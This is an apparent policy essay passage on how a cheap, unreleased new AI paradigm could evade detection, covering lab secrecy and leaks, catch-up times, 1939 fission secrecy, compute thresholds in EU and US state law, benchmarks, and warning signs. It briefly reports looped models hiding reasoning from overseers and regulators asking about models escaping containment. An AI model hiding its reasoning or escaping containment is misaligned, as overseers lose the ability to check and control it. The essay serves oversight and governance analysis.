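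Other well-known researchers have made similar bets. LeCun's AMI raised about $1 billion in March 2026 for its world models. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a company built around learning by trial and error. These companies are publicly known, but their progress is hard for outsiders to see. The companies have enough money to test a new method at large scale, and they don't need customers yet, so they have little commercial reason to show their early results.

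When Patel asked how to make a machine learn as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions about it, but that people no longer discuss every machine-learning idea freely, and this was one they kept to themselves. He is now less committed to building superintelligence before releasing anything, and puts more weight on showing AI to the public in stages, because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. He may change his mind after a real discovery, but if he didn't, *t*₂ would come earlier.

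### What the companies stopped publishing

Until about 2023 the leading laboratories published most of their important ideas. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March of that year left out the model's size, design, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. According to a headline on Slashdot (2023) two months later, Google had shared its AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up.

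Google DeepMind has again tightened its rules on publishing research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a six-month embargo on some papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The embargo covers "strategic" papers on generative AI, and Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers now. Outsiders know of the policy mainly through insiders, since the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

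A six-month delay would shorten the warning only slightly if every paper came out afterwards. The approvals matter more, because a paper that isn't approved may never appear. Researchers said DeepMind also held back results in which Google's own models did badly, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Results like these could help outsiders judge whether LLMs are running into limits, which they would need to know to decide whether AGI depends on a new idea.

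Outside evaluators see more than the public does, but they may not see how the models are designed. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The exceptions include model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, which relays a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI want some control over what evaluators publish. The companies are considering having staff accompany evaluators and barring evaluators from working for several laboratories at once.

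### Leaks, departures and theft

The most revealing leak so far came just before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, when the news site The Information reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped Transformer. An ordinary LLM passes information through its layers once for each word it produces. A looped model sends the result back through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this can make a smaller model more capable, but gives developers less written reasoning to check for bad behaviour.

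Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered at once that Astra's computation was at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's. He did not deny that the model looped.

The technique itself was already public. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) cites a 2025 Google paper in which a model with *k* layers, looped *L* times, came close to an ordinary model with *k* × *L* layers on a number of reasoning tasks. By that rule, 20 layers looped three times would perform roughly as well as 60. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reportedly discussed the technique too, according to a third-hand report in Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*. Eight days after the leak, Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) explained such designs to the public from published research, but still treated Astra's design as a rumour.

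If the leak was accurate, OpenAI's secret was that one of many published proposals had worked in a leading model. Rivals learned this only days before they could buy the product, so OpenAI kept the secret for as long as it needed to.

OpenAI then looked for the source. Its security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, and the company fired them a week later. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI cited violations of its policies on sensitive information and denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. The three say they leaked nothing, and so does Greenblatt, whom the investigators suspected of passing the information on and who has since joined METR. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that the firings had made former colleagues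 afraid to speak.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, a rule that protects designs can also silence the employees most likely to warn about them. The three had been arguing inside OpenAI against designs that hide a model's reasoning, and employees like them might be the first to worry about a dangerous new paradigm.

Researchers also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that keep some people out of the industry for up to a year after they leave DeepMind. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce noncompete clauses. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired several people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, including Trapit Bansal and Shengjia Zhao. If the missing idea is as simple as Byrnes believes,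 one departing employee could remember all of it.

Theft can stay hidden much longer than a leak to the press. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of staff discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it. In another case, a Google engineer named Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Known cases are a poor guide to the total number of thefts, because undetected thefts aren't counted.

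Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its files. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. In the summer of 2026, American officials accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, of doing this with American models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from copying and how much from its developers' own work. A competitor can distil only a system it can send questions to, so this method would not work on a new kind of AI that its makers kept private.

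### How long rivals took

One way to measure how long an advantage lasts is to see how long it takes for someone to release an open-weight model of similar ability, meaning one whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. OPT-175B doesn't fully fit this definition because Meta gave its weights only to researchers whose requests it approved.

| Advance | First public version | Similar open-weight model | Interval | Was the method public? |
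|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 (approved researchers only) | 24 months | Mostly |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 16 months | No |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | In outline |

Three cases can't establish a trend, and "similar" is a loose standard. Still, the longest wait followed GPT-3, the advance whose method OpenAI had described most fully. Few organisations then wanted to pay for a model that size, whereas by 2024 every large laboratory wanted to match o1. How much rivals wanted a similar model, and whether they already had a base model to build on, probably mattered more than how well OpenAI kept its methods secret.

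Some of them moved even faster than the table suggests. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview, Alibaba followed about a week later, and Google had one within about three months of o1-preview. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. According to Transformer, Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models in the summer of 2026, but the gap was small enough to alarm Washington.

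These intervals start when a company makes its work public, which may be long after the work succeeds. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff had warned the board about a project called Q*, which later reporting linked to o1. DeepSeek caught up 14 months after the Reuters report, and for the first ten of those months outsiders had little more than rumours. A company that wanted to keep a new paradigm off the market could make that first period much longer.

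### Knowing that it works

Knowing that a method exists is different from knowing how to copy it. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it kept the details of the training method and the model's raw reasoning secret, partly to protect its competitive advantage. But it disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on written reasoning, and that results improved with more training and when the model had more time to think.

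Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly where to look. Many guessed that OpenAI had used an elaborate search procedure. DeepSeek found that a simpler method was enough. It let the model write out long attempts and rewarded it when the final answer was right. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of R1's extra training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from.

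Then DeepSeek published the method. Within a week, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues had reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, for about $30. Rivals had needed months to rediscover the method when they had only a description of what it did.

Knowing that a breakthrough has happened can help others work out how it was done, as it did for physicists from Germany's wartime uranium project. In August 1945 ten German scientists were prisoners at Farm Hall, an English country house where the British secretly recorded their conversations. When they heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic. Eight days later, with no new data except the news that someone had built an atomic bomb, he gave the others a largely correct lecture on how one would work.

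News of a breakthrough helps other researchers most when there are few possible explanations for it. Researchers already had reinforcement learning and written reasoning when o1 appeared, and Heisenberg already knew the physics when he heard about the atomic bomb. An announcement that someone had found the brain's learning method would narrow the search much less, because neuroscientists have dozens of theories about it. But it would bring money and people to all of those theories, and to the small field that Byrnes says hardly anyone watches. Sutskever told Patel that he expects several such systems to appear at about the same time.

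According to Epoch AI, if others could easily reproduce each advance, one laboratory would catch up soon after another made a breakthrough. Soon after the best models could help a novice build a biological weapon, novices could also afford to train such models themselves. Whether they could afford it depends on the price of hardware. In comments to investors that leaked in the summer of 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a leading model but Huawei could supply only 16,000, Transformer reports. A company that short of chips can fully understand a rival's method and still be unable to use it at full scale.

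### The physicists who disagreed about silence

Physicists faced the same choice in early 1939, weeks after they learned that uranium could split: whether to publish evidence that a chain reaction was possible. On 2 February, Szilard wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and suggested that they might keep such results out of the journals. No one had yet measured how many new neutrons each split released.

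Fermi disliked the idea of secrecy, and Niels Bohr argued that physics depended on openness. Szilard later said that he and Fermi had disagreed about what caution required. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and preparing for it.

In March the Columbia physicists, including Fermi, agreed to delay their own papers. Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had already sent its first results to the journal *Nature*. The group refused to join the delay and in April published an estimate of 3.5 new neutrons for each split nucleus. The estimate was too high, but it suggested that a chain reaction would work. The Americans gave up the delay and published as well. Within days of the April paper, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive of enormous power.

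Secrecy worked better the following year, after the war had begun. Gregory Breit, a physicist in the United States, persuaded scientists and journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which could hold them back. The journals still recorded when each paper arrived, so authors would get the credit later. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper suggesting that ordinary uranium could be turned into a new explosive element, and it came out in 1946. But in June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of element 93, the step before plutonium, and the British protested.

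One withheld result may have made a large difference. Fermi's group had measured how few neutrons pure graphite absorbs, and Szilard persuaded his colleagues, over Fermi's angry objections, not to publish the number. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured it and got far too high a figure, probably because of impurities. The German project relied on heavy water instead, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this set the Germans back, since the expense of graphite also counted against it. Secrecy also drew attention to the American work, because in 1942 the missing papers helped convince a Soviet physicist that the Americans were working on a bomb.

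Fission results were published openly in early 1939, so several governments learned of them at about the same time. Most acted slowly. The United States had the results in the same months as Germany, and Roosevelt received a warning letter signed by Einstein that October, yet he did not approve a full-scale effort until two years later. There was time for this delay because the bomb still required factories.

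### What each choice does to notice

The 1939 dispute can be put in terms of the four dates. Publication moves *t*₂ to the moment of discovery, but it also makes *t*₄ earlier by letting other groups work on the idea. Secrecy delays both dates. Publication gives more usable notice only if it shortens development by less than the time the idea would otherwise have stayed hidden.

As an invented example, suppose that whoever finds the idea would need five years to build a dangerous system alone, that many groups working openly would need three, and that governments would take two years to accept the evidence in either case.

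| What the finder does | Discovery to danger | Time hidden | Time spent arguing | Usable notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 3 years | 0 | 2 years | 1 year |
| Keeps it secret for four years | 5 years | 4 years | 2 years | −1 year |
| Keeps the method secret, but its existence leaks after one year | 5 years | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |

The leak gives the most notice because outsiders learn that something exists without learning how to build it. But the news would prompt rivals to search for the method, as o1 did, and if they found it within months, the notice in the last row would shrink toward that in the first. A leak about an unimpressive prototype might also fail to persuade anyone, which would prolong the argument.

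People may not recognise a breakthrough's importance even after it is published, as the Transformer's early years showed. Physicists recognised the danger of fission within weeks because they could use existing theory to calculate how much energy a chain reaction would release. Readers would have no comparable theory for identifying which new learning algorithm leads to AGI, so the method might be available to everyone while almost no one realised its significance.

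The number of groups with the method also matters, and it depends heavily on the cost of hardware. If the first working version needs 100,000 chips, publication adds perhaps a few dozen capable groups, many of which might have rediscovered the idea within months anyway. Secrecy then adds little safety and removes the warning that publication would give. If the first version needs a few hundred chips, publication gives the method to tens of thousands of groups and can't be undone. A finder who kept the method secret by mistake could still publish it later.

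Breit's committee was between the two, because a few people with official standing could read papers that the public could not. Its members were physicists who understood the papers, and the physicists who wrote them cooperated because they shared a fear of Germany. AI companies mostly fear each other, and Anthropic's agreement with METR leaves out the design of its models, which a new paradigm would change.

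## What current laws and benchmarks would miss

Governments would notice a dangerous new system mainly through laws that require some developers to report on what they are building and benchmarks that measure what models can do. Lawmakers and testers designed both with LLMs in mind, so both could miss a cheap system that learned in a different way.

### The thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act has two compute thresholds. Above 10²³ FLOP, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose, according to a Tech Jacks Solutions briefing for compliance staff. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer must then also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report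 serious incidents and secure it against attack. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

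New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same 10²⁶ threshold. Its first version also covered smaller models distilled from large ones if the computing cost more than $5 million, though it exempted universities doing academic research, according to JD Supra. In 2026 the state adopted California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). That definition doesn't mention distillation. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

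Both states reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue threshold. This test works badly for a company that has decided not to sell anything yet. The 36,000 GPUs that Sutskever's SSI could afford would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month at full speed, but without a product SSI would probably not count as a large developer. It would then not have to send California summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses only internally.

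### How far below the thresholds a small run would fall

The next table compares these thresholds with four of the training totals worked out earlier from the human brain.

| Training run | EU, general-purpose (10²³) | EU, systemic risk (10²⁵) | California and New York (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP (one GPU for two weeks) | 83 times under | about 8,000 times under | about 80,000 times under |
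| 3 × 10²³ (one human lifetime) | 3 times over | 33 times under | 333 times under |
| 10²⁴ (Cotra's lifetime sum) | 10 times over | 10 times under | 100 times under |
| 10²⁷ (Cotra's first median) | 10,000 times over | 100 times over | 10 times over |

All three laws would apply to the developer if Cotra's median is right, and none would if Byrnes is right. In the middle rows, the developer would cross only the EU's lower threshold, which doesn't require it to find out whether the model is dangerous.

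Even the lower threshold matters only once the developer puts the model on the EU market. Before then, the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, a September 2026 analysis by Huijts, concludes that incidents during internal testing may therefore escape the Act. Byrnes expects no release before superintelligence, so on his account the exemption would cover the whole dangerous period. A university group, a start-up or an individual who trained a human-level learner with 3 × 10²³ FLOP and kept it private would have no obligations under the compute rules of any of the three laws. The EU Act's bans on some uses of AI, such as manipulative techniques, apply regardless of compute, but only when someone uses the system that way.

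The hundred attempts in the earlier example would together exceed the EU's higher computing threshold. But the law counts computing meant to improve the model that the developer eventually releases, so it would probably leave out attempts that contributed nothing to that model.

The legal definitions could also exclude a system that learns in an unusual way, whatever its size. California's covers only models trained on "a broad data set". A system that learned mostly by acting in a virtual world might not meet that definition, and one that couldn't yet produce language wouldn't meet the EU's usual test for a general-purpose model.

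The AI Act also relies on developers to give advance warning. Its rules assume that companies will know before they finish training that they will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, because, as Pinsent Masons notes, such training takes a lot of planning. That is reasonable for a run that costs $6.7 million in rented computing, but a developer doesn't have to plan far ahead to spend $800.

California's legislators saw part of this gap. In *California SB 53* (2025), they found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the leading ones, may later pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that the state may then need another law. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027. This works if small developers become dangerous gradually. But New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Byrnes allows at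 most two years between a new kind of AI looking irrelevant and superintelligence, so a law that slow to take effect would use up most of that time, even if legislators passed it as soon as the system looked important.

### A cheap first filter

In July 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models regularly outperform larger, older ones. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run by letting it reason at length, use tools or learn from a better model's answers, and a count of training FLOP misses much of this improvement. Hooker considered fixed thresholds such as 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP shortsighted and likely to fail. If governments used compute at all, she wanted a threshold that changed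 as the field did, alongside other measures of risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had defended thresholds two months earlier in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but argued that a regulator can measure it cheaply before a model exists, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it has been trained. They therefore proposed using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then use other evidence to decide what the developer has to do.

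This answers much of Hooker's criticism. If a filter flags a harmless model, a closer look corrects the mistake with modest effort. But nobody looks closely at a dangerous model that the filter misses. For LLMs that risk is tolerable, since a model far below the threshold is usually well behind the leading models. If general AI needs a new learning method, the relationship between compute and capability that justifies the filter would change.

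Lowering the threshold would bring many more projects under regulation. At $2.40 a GPU-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $67 million, so a threshold at that level affects only a small number of companies. To catch the lifetime run, a regulator would have to cover projects that cost $200,000, most of them ordinary and harmless. To catch a single GPU running for two weeks, it would have to cover hobbyists. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who play with small models and post the results online that he considers the idea "a waste of time to even talk about".

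Strict caps have the same weakness. A proposed international agreement that Forethought discusses would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would fit under the cap in about two years. They therefore wanted to restrict some research on algorithms as well, which they admitted would be controversial. Forethought replies that if most improvements depend on scale, a cap would hold back progress for longer than the drafters feared. That is a good argument about LLMs, but the lifetime run is already below the cap.

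### Which way the EU threshold may move

The EU's debate over whether its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is out of date is mostly about models that the rule covers unnecessarily. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and prominent voice on AI risk, also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to contest the presumption that their models pose systemic risk. By April 2026, dozens of models were about to pass the threshold and the Commission still hadn't committed to a change (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

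The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold for better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models at a given time. Those models use more compute as companies spend more, so for that purpose the threshold should rise. If the purpose were to catch any model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall, because better algorithms reach that level with less compute. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would take 10²³ in 2028.

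### Designating a model on other grounds

The EU considers more than compute when deciding which AI models pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the compute threshold, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do. A model that matches the most advanced ones falls into the systemic-risk category however little compute it took, and its developer has to notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, based on factors such as the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it.

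On paper, this power covers a very capable model trained for $200,000. California and New York have no equivalent, so the EU's law would work better if AGI needs little compute. But the power applies only to models on the market, and the Commission has to know about a model before it can designate it. Counting users also wouldn't help identify a system that nobody outside the laboratory has used.

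The Commission has also put little work into this route. An internal document listed the criteria for designating models among the rules it would not prioritise in 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. The scientists took up their posts only in June 2026. They contributed to questions that the EU's AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped its containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The officials already knew about those companies and their incidents, but nothing comparable would lead them to a small group with an odd learning algorithm.

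### What time horizons measure

A test of ability should work better than a FLOP count, because it doesn't matter how the developer built the system. The best-known measure of general progress is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR has people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes. The curve has roughly this form:

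chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model completes half of two-hour tasks and a quarter of six-hour tasks.

Time horizons have been a good guide to LLMs because *h* has risen fairly steadily for years, but the series is now hard to extend. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models had already reached.

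METR compares models with people who have spent years learning to program, and LLMs get most of that knowledge from their training text. A new kind of system that learned as a person does, but hadn't yet studied programming, would fail nearly every task, as most clever adults would. Its time horizon would be close to zero, which wouldn't show how long it needed to become an expert. METR also tests only models that companies release or share with it.

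### A test that needs little knowledge

ARC-AGI-3 is much fairer to a learner that starts out ignorant. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built it from small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. Anyone who took the March result as proof that AI was far from learning like a person had less than six months to reconsider. The test did show the progress in stages, and the July score was a clear warning of the September one. But these were LLM-based systems from two of the most closely watched companies in the world, which had strong reasons to publicise a good result.

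The foundation also ran Astra that day with different surrounding software, including features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, and it scored 99.9%. If the software around a model can change its score that much, a poor score for an unfamiliar design is weak evidence that the design is poor, because few people would have spent time building the right software for it.

An earlier ARC test shows that a benchmark can pick out a tiny system that isn't an LLM. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with seven million adjustable numbers. She reported that it solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver must find the rule behind a few coloured grids. Most LLMs of the time did worse. Training took two or three days on four GPUs, which is at most about 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth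 of the EU's higher threshold. That was too little for any compute rule to cover the model, but AI researchers noticed it within days.

The model could only solve puzzles, so nobody needed to act. The case is still the best reason to think that benchmarks would help, since a small group with a new method has a strong incentive to beat the large companies in public. It also shows that a single score can't distinguish a system that is good at one kind of task from an early general learner.

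### Whether the score would come before the danger

If a brain-like system develops in roughly the order a child does, it could probably play ARC-AGI-3's games once it reached the level of a ten-year-old, well before it could do science. Byrnes guesses that training from nothing to adult ability would take two weeks. If those two weeks correspond to twenty years of growing up, the system would reach a ten-year-old's level after one week, so a good score would come about a week before adult ability. Earlier, weaker versions might give longer notice if they got stuck at a child's level, as Greenblatt's view would suggest, but Byrnes expects most of them to remain toy demonstrations, which wouldn't score at all.

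Tests for dangerous abilities have a related problem. An LLM doesn't learn lastingly after training, so a test that finds it can't make a pathogen more dangerous stays useful for a while, although better software or tools can still bring out new abilities. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that a system which keeps learning might fail a test and later work out the answer. In his example, a system whose training never covered cryptocurrency might know nothing about it when asked, then spend a day reading and experimenting and understand it better than any human expert.

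Evaluators would need to measure how fast such a system learns, because a list of what it knows on the day of the test would be misleading. Developers and regulators now rely heavily on such lists. A system that had read no biology would appear safe on a test of biological knowledge, and its developer could honestly report that it was harmless.

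## Signs that could reveal a breakthrough early

A system that needs little compute and that its makers don't sell could go undetected by both compute thresholds and benchmarks. The idea behind it might still leave evidence, because researchers have to test it, find people to develop it and decide whether to publish it. People could watch for at least seven signs.

| Sign | Who could see it first | How early |
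|---|---|---|
| An advantage that grows across small training runs | Anyone with the method and a few GPUs | Possibly years before a large run |
| Learning from far less data or experience | The developers, then readers of their paper | Once a small version works |
| More ability than the known compute or price explains | Customers and outside testers | At release |
| Sudden silence, hiring or secrecy | Analysts who follow papers and job moves | Months or years after the work goes quiet |
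| Private reports of large efficiency gains | A government agency | Soon after the developer measures the gain |
| Warnings from staff or evaluators inside a laboratory | Regulators, boards or journalists | Any time after the discovery |
| Independent tests of new designs | The team that runs them | Weeks after publication |

### The slope of an advantage

How fast an algorithm's advantage grows can matter more than its size in any one test. If the compute-equivalent gain follows a power law, every tenfold increase in the compute *C* multiplies the gain by the same factor:

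gain = *k* × *C*^*s*

Here *k* is a constant and *s* is the slope of the line on a chart whose axes both rise in powers of ten. The first measurements by Gundlach's team, as Forethought reports them, put the Transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷. Those two points are enough to work out the slope:

*s* = log(28 ÷ 6) ÷ log(10¹⁷ ÷ 10¹⁵) = 0.67 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.33

A run of 10²⁰ FLOP is another thousand times larger, so a naive projection multiplies the gain by 1,000^0.33, or about ten, to give nearly 300.

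The test is cheap. The final experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* took three days on eight V100s, a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2017. Even at $2.40 an hour per GPU, the price of much newer chips, they would cost less than $1,400. Someone could have measured the slope within months of the Transformer's publication.

Someone watching for breakthroughs in 2017 would probably have missed the Transformer's importance. The Transformer paper was about translation, and it compared models at only one or two sizes. Its smaller model beat Google's LSTM-based translation system with about a seventh of the training compute, which was a good result but didn't show how the advantage would change with scale. Few people were measuring how performance improved with scale at all. In December 2017, six months after the Transformer paper, a team at Baidu published evidence that error falls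 along predictable power laws as training data grows.

Anyone who did draw the line would have had trouble defending it. A sceptic could reply that the LSTM was badly tuned. The projection is also fragile. The revised version of Gundlach's study found that the Transformer's error falls with compute to the power 0.093 and the LSTM's to the power 0.067, which gives a slope of

*s* = 1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093 ≈ 0.28

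With the same 28-fold gain at 10¹⁷ FLOP, that small change lowers the projected gain at 10²⁰ FLOP from nearly 300-fold to about 190-fold. When the team widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, its estimate of all algorithmic progress by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The size of a gain can remain uncertain even in hindsight. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used 103 Transformers and 127 other models to estimate the Transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

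Even a correct projection would have covered only how efficiently the design could predict text. In 2017 nobody could have worked out from a 300-fold efficiency gain that the same design would one day write software.

Some good ideas also show no growing benefit in small tests. The 2022 correction to how developers divide computing between model size and training data made almost no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but brought a gain of about tenfold or more in the largest runs. Gundlach's team thinks some algorithms may do harm in small tests and help in large ones, and a monitor relying on small tests would reject them.

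If AGI depends on a new idea, an old method levelling off while the new one keeps improving would be much stronger evidence of a breakthrough than a steep improvement curve. But the monitor would need a task on which LLMs really level off, and such tasks have been hard to find.

### Learning from far less

LeCun, Sutskever and Byrnes disagree about much else, but all three think people learn in a way that today's models don't. A system that could learn from about as much experience as a person needs would be the most direct evidence that someone had found the missing idea. Price and colleagues also count more data-efficient algorithms as one of two channels with high potential impact, though they mean improvements on the Transformer.

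Researchers can measure how efficiently programs learn by fixing the amount of data and comparing the results. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens. A test for game-playing programs allows two hours of practice on each of 26 Atari games. An unusual result on either test would be public, and it would come from a small model long before anyone built a large one.

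One such result was a false alarm. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero, by Weirui Ye and colleagues, averaged nearly twice the score of human testers after two hours of play on each game. It was a real improvement in learning from little experience, but it worked on simple games with clear scores, and nothing dangerous followed.

Developers can also hide how much data a system has learned from, sometimes without meaning to. A model that has read most of the internet may pick up a new game from ten examples because it has already read descriptions of a thousand similar games. A small model trained on a larger model's answers benefits from the data the larger one was trained on. A monitor would have to count all of this data, which usually only the developer could do.

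If Byrnes is right that early versions of a brain-like system would be hopeless at language, those versions would do badly in BabyLM. They might do better on a test of how quickly a system learns to control something unfamiliar. People watching for a breakthrough would therefore need contests in several kinds of learning, including some that have never involved LLMs.

### More ability than the compute explains

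Outsiders can compare what a released model does with the compute used to build it. A model that performs far above the trend might contain a new idea, but outsiders need to know the trend to tell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and says that factors from two to six remain possible. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, collects estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

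Suppose that a certain level of ability took 10²⁶ FLOP two years ago, and that a company now reaches it with 10²⁴.

| Assumed yearly fall in compute | Compute one would expect now | How the new model compares |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 25 times better than expected |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 times better |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 3 times better |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 36 times worse |

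The same model looks like a breakthrough in the first two rows and a disappointment in the last. The sixtyfold estimate isn't the right comparison for a new learning algorithm because it includes gains from better data and from copying larger models. But an outsider who sees only the finished model can't separate those gains from the effect of a new idea.

The best real example is DeepSeek-V3, which used about an eleventh of the chip-hours of Meta's Llama 3.1. A new paradigm might have produced that gap. DeepSeek published its methods, and Josephson lists the main ones as a more compact form of the Transformer's attention step, a mixture-of-experts design and lower-precision arithmetic. If the company had kept its methods secret, outsiders would have had to consider not only a new idea but also better data, imitation of other models and an undercount of the chip-hours. A low price is even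 weaker evidence, because a company can sell at a loss to win customers.

This sign appears only when someone releases a system. It would give early warning if early versions are weak and go on sale, as Greenblatt and Christiano expect, but not if the first release comes after superintelligence has been built.

### Silence and hiring

Secret research can be revealed when scientists stop publishing. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for responses to his work on uranium. He found none, and noticed that the leading fission researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He wrote to Stalin that April, about two years after the Americans had begun to withhold papers.

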